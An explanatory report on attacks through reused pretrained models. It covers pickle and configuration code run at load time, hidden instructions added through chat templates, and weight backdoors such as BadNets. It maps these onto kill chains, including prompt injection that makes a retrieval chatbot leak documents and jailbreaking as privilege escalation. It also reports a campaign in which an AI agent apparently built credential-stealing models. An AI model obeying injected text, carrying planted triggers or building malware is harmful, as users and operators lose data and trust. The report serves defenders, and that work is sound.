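# Attacks through reused pretrained models: the cyber kill chain for AI systems and the checks on where a model came from

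## Pretrained models, how they are reused, and how one can be malicious

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone else has already trained and that a developer reuses as the starting point for a new system or as one part of it. Most AI systems contain at least one. A firm that wants to sort customer emails, or a carmaker that wants a camera to recognise road signs, seldom trains a network from scratch. Its engineers download one that already handles language or images and adapt it. Much of the worry about this practice began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put the time needed to adapt an image network at a few hours on a single graphics processor, compared with weeks on many processors to train one from scratch.

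Engineers who reuse a model also take on whatever its maker, or anyone who handled the files afterwards, put into it, and they have no easy way to see what that is. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where φ is a simple fixed function and wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs match the training examples. A large model has billions of them. A programmer can read the source code of ordinary software and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do that reliably with weights. Users therefore judge a model by trying it on examples, which leaves open how it behaves on inputs they never tried.

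In an attack through a pretrained model, the target is an AI system. The attacker tampers with the model, and the victim is whoever builds on it. Criminals also use AI as a tool, for instance to write phishing emails or to look for flaws in other people's software. Checking where a model came from doesn't protect against these uses, since the victims may not run any AI.

### What a model package contains

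A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, the model package. The names below are the common ones for language models.

| Part | Typical file | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, or older `.bin` and `.pt` files | The learned numbers, by far the largest part; big models come in several numbered pieces |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The network's design: how many layers, how wide, which standard architecture |
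| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary and rules that cut text into short pieces, called tokens, and give each a number |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in the tokenizer's settings | A small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Program code (optional) | `.py` files | Python code for a network design that the standard software lacks |
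| Model card (optional) | `README.md` | A description for people: purpose, training data, licence |

To load the model, a program reads the configuration, builds an empty network of that shape and fills in the weights. If the configuration points to Python code in the package, the program may run that code too, normally only after the user has allowed it. For each message, the program then passes the whole conversation through the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and may add a standing instruction at the top. The tokenizer converts the resulting text into numbers, the network computes the answer one token at a time, and the tokenizer converts it back into words.

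Some formats pack nearly all of this into one file. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on laptops, holds the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. Someone who thinks of a GGUF download as "just the weights" has therefore also downloaded a script, the chat template.

### Where packages come from

Most people get model packages from a model hub, a public website where anyone can publish and download them. In 2017 the most popular collection, the Caffe Model Zoo, had 39 models. The largest hub today is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. On 28 October, the count on Hugging Face's *Models* page was 3,192,960.

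Very few of these models account for most downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese press account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that 85.6% of the models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker who corrupts a popular model reaches many users at once. Attackers can also use the rest of the hub, which holds millions of packages that hardly anyone has examined. Documentation is often missing or brief. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a model card for only 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words.

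Huang (2026) announced on 3 September, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, that the AI chip maker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and to rival hardware. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulatory clearance. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

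### How people reuse a model

The oldest method is to use the network as a fixed feature extractor. The early layers of an image network respond to edges and shapes that appear in almost any picture, so a developer removes only the final layer or layers and trains replacements with one output for each new category. The remaining layers stay exactly as the original maker trained them.

Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for the new use, which may change any of the weights. But the weights start from the original maker's values, and a short round of fine-tuning may change them only slightly.

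An adapter adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 32, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, under 2% of the 16.8 million in W. People publish adapters separately from the models they modify, so a working model may combine weights from two publishers the user doesn't know.

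Merging needs no training. A developer combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, often by a weighted average. The merged model has several parents and may inherit something from each.

Quantization shrinks a model's file by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 28 billion weights takes about 56 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 at 4 bits, a difference that can determine whether it fits on a home computer. Third parties do much of this conversion, and their copies can be downloaded more often than the original. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face listed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own release of V4.1 Flash and 1.38 million for a quantized copy from another group, ISTA-DASLab.

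Developers can apply these steps one after another. Laufer and colleagues traced the family of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 descendants over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had offspring. Alibaba's Qwen series has far more descendants, over 170,000 according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model depends on every publisher in its line of descent but may know the name of only the last.

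### Where the harm can sit

A malicious package can cause harm through code that runs when it is loaded, through its chat template, or through its weights. These routes differ mainly in what the victim has to do before the attack takes effect.

A malicious model can run code as soon as the victim loads it, even if the model never makes a prediction. Pickle, the Python format in which developers long saved model weights, can contain instructions that the computer executes while unpacking the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) points to a second route, in which malicious configuration files start code during loading while the weights file itself stays clean. In both cases the code, like ordinary malware, has the same access to files, passwords and the network as the program that loaded the model.

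An attacker can edit the chat template, a script that runs during each conversation, so that it adds a hidden instruction to the text the model reads, either every time or only when a message contains a certain word. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the original weights would not reveal the attack. The attack works only if the victim runs the model with the template from the package, and some services supply their own template instead.

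A backdoor in a model's weights stays inactive until its trigger occurs, which can be an input pattern, a phrase or a circumstance. The victim can load the model, test it and use it for months, and it will behave well until then. If the system takes input from the public, the attacker may send the triggering input. Otherwise, the attacker may have chosen one that users will eventually supply themselves. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) used a circumstance as the trigger. They trained an adapter that made a language model leak a secret once the model could run commands on a computer. They stored the adapter in a format that holds only numbers, so the model was safe to load but malicious when run.

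These distinctions are a little less clear in practice, because some file formats store the network's computation along with its weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in the computation. Nguyen and colleagues call hidden changes of this kind "backdoors", whereas most of the research uses the word for behaviour learned in training.

They also searched open-source projects for references to 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22.1%, named in the code of at least one project, and another 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. One flagged text classifier had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. These figures measure exposure, because a flag often marks a weakness, such as a format that permits code to run, and does not prove that anyone planted an attack. A project that names a model in its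 code may also no longer load it. In all the recurring code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues extracted, they saw no developer verifying where a model came from.

### BadNets: the stop sign and the sticker

Gu and colleagues assume a user who obtains a trained network from a stranger, tests it on a private set of images, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore needs the network to stay accurate on normal images but fail on images that contain a trigger. The user also fixes the network's design, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and must encode the attack entirely in the weights.

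They planted it by adding training images that contained the trigger and carried a false label. A trial on handwritten digits worked almost perfectly with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They then trained a network on 8,612 images of American traffic to find signs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

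Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that a model classifies correctly. It was 89.3% for the backdoored network and 90.0% for an honestly trained one. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. The rate was 94.2% with a bomb sticker and 93.7% with a flower sticker. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

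A gap of 0.7 points in clean accuracy would not alarm users. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but users would need an untampered network for comparison to notice the drop, and anyone who had one would have no reason to download a stranger's.

In the last experiment, a user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish road signs, which fall into five categories. The user keeps the early layers fixed and retrains the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the resulting networks on signs with and without the yellow square.

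| Swedish network built on | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The backdoored network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The sticker lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, but the backdoored network still classified most stickered signs correctly. It also did better than the honest network on clean signs, so a user choosing between them on test scores would have picked the backdoored one. The third row shows a version in which the researchers amplified the backdoor's signal before handing the network over. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this version. Its accuracy on clean signs also fell, which a user might have noticed.

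The conditions favoured the attacker because the two tasks were closely related and the user did not retrain the layers that had learned to detect the sticker. Later researchers studied cases that are harder for the attacker, including users who retrain every weight.

Gu and colleagues then looked at how people got their models in 2017. Many entries in the Caffe Model Zoo came with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that is computed from its contents and changes if they do. Another 22 entries listed no hash. One popular model's hash did not match its file. The researchers suspected that the model's author had replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

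## Mapping an attack with the cyber kill chain

An attack on a computer system usually takes several steps, and a defender who can list them can look for a way to stop each one. The best-known list is the cyber kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, published in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, which divides an attack on a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). It calls them a chain because a failure in any one interrupts the rest. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the idea to defence, where the aim is to break the chain before an intruder completes it.

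The cyber kill chain originally described attacks by well-funded spies who try for years to get into the same company or ministry. A malicious pretrained model reaches its victims differently, so some of the stages need changing to fit it.

### The seven stages

1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponization.** The intruder combines a remote access program with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and packs both into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
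3. **Delivery.** The intruder gets the package to the target. From 2004 to 2010 Lockheed Martin's incident response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. **Exploitation.** The intruder's code starts running on the victim's machine. It may use a flaw in a program, trick the user, or rely on a feature of the operating system that runs code automatically.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a remote access program, which gives the intruder a lasting foothold.
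6. **Command and control.** The infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can then steer it by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The intruder does what the attack was for. Usually this means copying data out, but it can also mean altering data, disrupting a system or moving on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", because an intruder must get through every stage. They conclude that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to common belief.

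Part of the argument is that persistent intruders reuse tools and servers because rebuilding everything for each attempt is impractical. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts over seven months. In December, the defenders detect the malicious file, block its delivery and find a previously unknown exploit in it. They would have learned nothing about the exploit if they had simply deleted the file. In March, the intruder returns with the same exploit in a new package, sent from new servers, and gets past the defences that worked in December, but at least one other defence holds. By June, the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

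The analysts also drew up a grid of the stages and six things a defender can do to an attack: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy it. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it starts. Empty cells in the grid show an organisation where it has no defence. If defenders detect an attack at a late stage, they should assume that the earlier stages succeeded and work out how.

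A defence at one stage can stop the whole attack, but it may fail. Suppose each stage has a single defence that stops an attack with probability p, independently of the others. An attack that must pass n stages then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If every defence works half the time, a seven-stage attack succeeds in 0.8% of attempts and a three-stage attack in 12.5%. Skipping stages therefore makes an attack much more likely to succeed, and some malicious models let attackers do this.

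### How AI changes the stages

An attacker's actions at each stage depend on how much of the AI system they control. Some attackers can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Tam Nguyen, 2017) describes this case. The attacker wants to get hostile network traffic past the classifiers that security teams use to separate it from normal traffic.

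Nguyen kept the names of the seven stages but changed most of their contents. In reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what kind of model the target uses and whether a related open-source model exists. In weaponization, the attacker prepares a small set of test inputs, or probes, and software that adjusts them, and in delivery sends the first probes. In exploitation, the attacker uses the classifier's outputs to build a copy to study privately. In installation, the attacker feeds misleading inputs to the original classifier until its operators retrain or adjust it to accept them.

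Copying a model can take many queries. In experiments Nguyen cites, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy the simplest kind of classifier, but 54,100 to copy a neural network with only 20 hidden units exactly. A well-guarded system would not allow that many, but Nguyen argues that an attacker could use a rougher copy, which would take far fewer.

For the demonstration, Nguyen trained a classifier on IBM's public Watson image service to tell domestic cats from female lions, using 50 pictures of each. The cats stood for normal traffic and the lions for attacks. An imaginary attacker sent the classifier six new pictures of each animal and recorded the labels and confidence scores. The attacker used the twelve results to build a second model, then ran pictures of bobcats, cheetahs, jaguars and tigers through it to predict how the first model would score them. The attacker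 then planned to find pictures that the first model scored at around 50% and send enough of them that its operators would move the boundary to let them in. Nguyen gave no measurements for that last step, so the demonstration illustrates the chain without testing whether it works.

Someone who publishes a pretrained model doesn't need to probe or copy it. But one of Nguyen's changes still applies: installation means altering what a model has learned, and no longer requires putting a program on anyone's computer.

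A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, because it reads both as text. An attacker who can place text where the model will read it may therefore be able to direct the model, a technique called prompt injection. Nvidia's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) divides such attacks into five stages. The attacker studies the application (recon) and places malicious input where the model will find it (poison). The model reads the input and follows it (hijack), the input remains in a memory or database (persist), and the model's output does harm through the tools or people that act on it (impact). If the model is an agent, meaning that it plans and acts by itself, the attacker can also continue the attack in a loop that Nvidia calls iterate/pivot, by poisoning more data sources, rewriting the agent's goals or making it fetch new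 instructions.

Nvidia's example is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. After discovering that the chatbot also indexes a public forum, an attacker posts a comment there containing an instruction in invisible characters. When another user asks about the comment's topic, the chatbot retrieves the comment along with confidential documents, and the model follows the instruction and encodes the documents in a web address. The user's browser loads that address, which sends the documents to the attacker's server. The attack keeps working without further effort from the attacker for as long as the comment stays in the database. The defender could break the chain by filtering the forum posts, by processing public and internal text in separate calls to the model, or by removing web addresses from its answers.

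Nvidia mentions poisoned training data under the poison stage. It lists conversation histories, memories, shared databases and agents' plans as places where an attack can persist, but not model weights.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats malicious prompts as a kind of malware, called promptware. Its seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Reconnaissance comes third because the attacker can use the injected text to make the model itself find out which files and tools it can reach. Lateral movement means spreading to other users or systems. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, for example, a malicious email made an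 AI email assistant copy the malicious text into the emails it sent, which could infect the recipients' assistants.

The chain has been applied to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went through four or more stages, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. None went through more than five. Many of these were researchers' demonstrations, so the rise partly reflects what researchers chose to attempt. The attacker kept control through prompts in only two cases. In one of them, from October 2024, the attacker planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub.

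A hidden instruction in a chat template fits this chain quite well. Most prompt injections come from a webpage or an email, but this one comes with the model package and enters the model's context in every conversation for as long as the victim uses the template.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and covers all of these cases. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. Both sort attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (how the attacker pursues it). Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Staging includes poisoning a model and training a substitute for it, and MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to counter. MITRE also labels techniques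 as feasible, demonstrated or realized, so readers can tell which ones attackers have actually used. MITRE classes a tampered model on a hub as AI Supply Chain Compromise, a technique for gaining initial access.

### A malicious pretrained model, stage by stage

Nguyen, Nvidia, and Brodt and colleagues all start with an attacker who targets someone else's model. But the publisher of a malicious pretrained model made or altered that model. Lockheed Martin's original stages can still describe this attack if there are separate columns for code that runs when the model loads and for a backdoor in the weights.

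| Stage | Code that runs on loading | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns which models and loading software people use, or just picks a name that they will search for | The attacker learns which models people build on and what inputs their systems accept |
| Weaponization | The attacker adds code to a package, which may not even contain a working model | The attacker trains the trigger and the response into a model that otherwise works normally |
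| Delivery | The attacker publishes the package and the victim downloads it | The same, or the victim downloads a fine-tune, merge or conversion that someone else made from it |
| Exploitation | The victim's software runs the code while opening the model | An input containing the trigger reaches the model, perhaps months later |
| Installation | The code may install a lasting foothold, or may finish in one run | The victim does this by putting the model into service |
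| Command and control | The code may contact the attacker's server | Usually none, since the trigger starts the behaviour |
| Actions on objectives | The code steals passwords and data or spreads to other machines | The model gives a wrong answer, leaks a secret or takes a harmful action |

The middle column stays close to the original kill chain. Hutchins and colleagues already counted the use of features that run code automatically as exploitation, and the pickle format has such a feature. Once the code is running, the victim faces an ordinary intrusion and can use ordinary defences. Attackers who have broken into a data centre or a device can take further steps, but these depend more on the environment than on the model.

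### Where the fit is poor

In the attacks Lockheed Martin's kill chain describes, the intruder chooses a target and sends it something. An attacker who uploads a malicious model to a hub has to wait for a victim to choose it, perhaps after comparing it with others and testing it. The attacker therefore has less control, and may not know who will download the model or when. Because the model is public, the hub's operator and outside researchers can examine it before most victims download it. An organisation can also make its engineers download models only from an approved list. However, a developer can unknowingly carry out part of the delivery by fine-tuning a backdoored model and publishing the result.

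With a backdoor, installation also comes before exploitation, because the victim puts the model into service before the trigger arrives. By the time a security team notices a triggered output, the model may be running in several products. To work backwards from that output, as Hutchins and colleagues advise, the team has to trace the download and the model's lineage, which is the chain of base models, fine-tunes, adapters, merges and conversions that produced the model.

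Clean-up is different too. Wiping the disk of an ordinary infected computer normally removes the program that gives the attacker a foothold, but a backdoor in a model returns if the engineers download the same model again. Models derived from the original may also carry the backdoor, as in the BadNets experiment with Swedish road signs. MITRE accounts for this in ATLAS, where the description of persistence includes manipulated models that an attacker leaves behind.

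The largest difference is in command and control. Hutchins and colleagues expected infected machines to contact the intruder's server, and network monitoring can catch that traffic. A backdoor doesn't need this contact, because the trigger arrives in a normal input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and the response leaves as a normal output. But a trigger gives the attacker less control than a command channel, because it starts a behaviour trained into the model beforehand and can't carry new orders unless the attacker also trained the model to follow them.

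Attackers who control an account on a hub can also make changes by publishing a new version of the package. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker first hid a remote access program for Windows at the end of GGUF files. Later the attacker changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. The number of downloads is an upper limit on the damage, which is probably far smaller because the program stays packed until someone runs the command. Users who stay on one fixed version of a package don't receive such later changes.

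A defender therefore has fewer stages at which to stop a backdoor attack. The attacker can do the reconnaissance and weaponization out of sight, the victim installs the model, and there may be no command traffic to detect. This leaves delivery, exploitation and the final action. If each defence works half the time, as in the earlier calculation, three defences let through 12.5% of attacks, about sixteen times as many as seven would. Exploitation is also hard to block when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

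### The ARTEX campaign

On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog reported a set of malicious models on Hugging Face that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, in detail. The agent was running in ARTEX, a hacking tool driven by a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. ARTEX's author had withdrawn the tool on 8 October, but the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition remained in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One of the copies contained a backdoor in the ordinary sense of a hidden way into a computer, so people using ARTEX also faced a supply-chain risk.

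The campaign lasted less than a day. The attacker used a new account to publish a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of real weights. The program could start in three ways: through a configuration file that pointed to the attacker's Python code, through two malicious pickle files, or through a chat template written to escape the restricted environment where templates normally run. The program collected passwords, keys and details of the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face.

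Fourteen seconds after publication, the program ran on the agent's own machine, which JFrog took to be a test. It uploaded the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list to the internet. The leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. The account then published nine malformed packages that tested how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another, mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights. Hugging Face did not flag that model, but it shut down the attacker's 13 repositories before the day was over.

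The evidence for weaponization is strong, since investigators had the malicious files and the attacker's leaked data. The evidence for delivery is partial. The attacker published the models, but JFrog found no data from a real victim. The one known case of exploitation took place on the attacker's own machine. The lack of victim data doesn't prove that nobody else loaded the models, because a victim's network could have blocked the upload.

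The evidence of reconnaissance is only indirect. The second model's program looked for particular folders and for the settings of certain databases and messaging software, a combination that seems to match one platform for running models. The attacker may therefore have had a target in mind, but nothing shows how they learned about it. The nine test packages could count as reconnaissance or as part of building the weapon.

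There is no sign of installation or of a command channel. The program finished in one run and uploaded data one way, to a site that many AI developers' machines contact every day, so a network monitor looking for calls to an unfamiliar server would have missed it. ThreatRoundup's mapping of the campaign to ATT&CK includes resource development, initial access, execution, credential access, discovery and exfiltration, but not persistence. The attacker is the only known victim of the final action, stealing credentials.

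This case also shows that a single mitigation breaks the chain only if it covers every route through its stage. Recent versions of PyTorch, the software that many developers use to load models, do not run code from pickle files by default. That would have blocked one route of attack through the first model, but not the route through its configuration file. Neither this default nor a scan of weights files would have stopped the second model, which had no weights file. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it. This defence acts at the end of the chain and would have stopped the theft however the program started, though an attacker could get round it by sending the data somewhere else.

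### The objection to a fixed sequence

Critics object that kill chains describe an idealised intrusion and that real attackers don't keep to the order. The cases above support the critics. The Mir2k attacker finished the weapon after delivering it, the ARTEX attacker skipped two stages, and with a backdoor, installation comes before exploitation. None of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues examined went through all seven stages of a chain designed for such attacks. A security team that expects the stages in order may look for the next one in the wrong place.

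ATT&CK avoids the problem. Splunk's *Cyber Kill Chains* points out that MITRE lists its tactics in no particular order and describes individual techniques in much more detail. An analyst can record only the tactics that appeared in the ARTEX campaign. Other critics have kept the idea of a chain and added to it. According to Rapid7's *Security Operations* (2021), the Unified Kill Chain has 18 phases in three groups, covering the initial foothold, movement through the network and the final action. It is meant to widen the original's scope and restore the order that ATT&CK leaves out.

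Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. They offer their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", which is a fair answer to the charge of inaccuracy. But if an attacker can skip a stage, a defence at that stage may not stop the attack, so the claim that any single mitigation is enough no longer holds.

A narrower version of the claim still holds, because some steps can't work until others have happened. Code in a model package can't run on a machine that never opens the package, and a trigger has no effect on a system that doesn't contain the backdoored model or one derived from it. Defences at these steps don't depend on the attacker following a fixed order. An unordered catalogue is better for naming what an attacker did, but it doesn't show these dependencies, so an analyst has good reason to use it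 alongside the kill chain.

An attack through a malicious pretrained model depends on the victim, or someone whose work the victim reuses, downloading the package. An organisation can control these downloads only if it knows which models it has and where they came from.

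## Listing the models in use and what they descend from

When a published model is reported to be malicious, a company needs to find out quickly whether it runs that model or anything built from it. In the October 2026 study described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University traced how far flagged models had already spread through open-source software.

### How flagged models spread

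The researchers took their 16,977 flagged models from Insights DB, a public database where the security company Protect AI records the results of its automated scans of Hugging Face. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for the exact name of each model. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and web apps on Hugging Face that used them.

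| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models, with 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages, from 111 repositories that mention a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned models | 419 descendants of 136 flagged models |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 apps that refer to 657 flagged models |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may never look at the code inside.

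To see how developers load these models, the researchers turned 1,156 Python files into graphs of how data moves through each program, then used an algorithm to find recurring patterns. In some patterns, the developer passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the name first goes into a variable or through a helper function, or the program loads the model only under a certain condition. These conditions were practical, such as whether the file was already on the disk. None of the 195 patterns checked the model's origin or its files.

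The researchers also examined 554 places where the code loads a flagged model in a way that its particular weakness could affect. They read the code but did not run it, and saw no safeguard in use in 553 of those places. That count is probably too high, because in 261 cases the developer had either switched a safeguard off or not mentioned it, and recent versions of PyTorch apply theirs by default.

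The classifier mentioned earlier, with 655,000 downloads, shows how a flaw spreads through reuse. It sorts text in several languages by sentiment, and Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, refers to the classifier in a plugin and publishes container images that include the plugin. Another 82 web apps use the classifier. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 new models with a combined 11,925 downloads, and only four of these have moved to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers. Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of the 24, so a user who looked one up would usually have seen no warning and would have had to know which model it came from to learn of the risk.

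A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most mentions (976) is a tiny one that Hugging Face engineers made for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues follow the scanner in calling some flagged files "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they warn that its labels are automatic and may be unreliable. The lack of a flag is even weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the scanner doesn't check for poisoned training data and so wouldn't be expected to flag the BadNets traffic-sign network.

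### What to record for each model

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies already keep for ordinary programs. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX records a model as another component, with a name, version, supplier and licence, and optionally a model card and a list of ancestors. SPDX has an AI profile with fields for a model's training, limitations, energy use, safety risk and degree of autonomy, and it links models to datasets through separate relationship entries.

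Suppose a retailer has fine-tuned the flagged sentiment classifier to sort customer messages. Its entry in CycloneDX could hold the following.

| What to record | Example | CycloneDX field |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | support-sentiment, version 3 | `name`, `version` |
| Maker | The retailer's data team | `supplier` |
| Parent, with exact revision | `pkg:huggingface/lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student@cf991100…` | `pedigree.ancestors` |
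| How it was made | Fine-tuning of all weights; script and settings in the team's code store | `pedigree.notes` |
| Training data | customer-messages-2026-03 | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` |
| File fingerprints | A SHA-256 hash for every file | `hashes` |
| Where it runs | Help-desk server; 8-bit copy in the phone app | `properties` |
| Known problems | Parent flagged for code that may run on loading | `vulnerabilities` |

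The characters after the @ sign identify one revision of the parent. The entry needs them because a publisher can replace the files behind a name, as the Mir2k attacker did. The 8-bit copy needs its own entry, with support-sentiment as its parent, and so does every adapter. If the company uses a model through an outside service, it can usually record only the provider, the model's name and the version.

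Searching source code for model names is a reasonable way to start the list, but it misses names stored in settings files or assembled at runtime. A company can also search its disks and container images for weights files. The list is easier to keep current if all downloads go through one internal server that logs them.

### How complete the records are

Software can fill in part of a record from a model's page on the hub. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores each record out of 100, based on how many fields it filled. The mean score was 54.3, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

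Even these middling scores overstate what publishers had written. Twenty of the points are for basic fields such as the record's serial number, which the generator supplies. A licence appeared in 73% of the records, training datasets in 39% and technical limitations in 17%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions had any real content. But the generator probably caused some of the gaps. It left the intended-use field empty in all 97,940 records, and it's hard to believe that no publisher had described an intended use.

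The score is also a poor guide to whether a company could trace a model. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include a parent model or file hashes, so a record could score well and still not help the company find copies or descendants. The company can add the parent model and hashes when it downloads the model, since it then has the files and knows where it got them.

### The base-model tag

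*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a working definition in which a model descends from another only if its maker reused the other's weights. Using the same design or code doesn't count. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) describes lineage as a directed graph, with a point for each model and an arrow for each change to the weights. An investigator can follow the arrows forward from a compromised model to find every model that may have inherited the fault, or backward from a misbehaving model to find where the fault may have entered.

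Most of what people know about which Hugging Face models descend from which comes from the base-model tag. Publishers fill in the tag themselves and may leave it out, and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share that omit a parent is lower than 70%. Publishers also tend not to state how they made a model from its parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that field empty in more than half of cases.

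Model cards fill some of the gaps. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card, or a card with nothing useful about the model's origin. Many of the remaining cards named only the original ancestor. After a manual review of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the direct parent, which is at most about a fifth of all the models. A card that omits the intermediate models is a problem for a defender, because the publisher of any of them could have added a backdoor.

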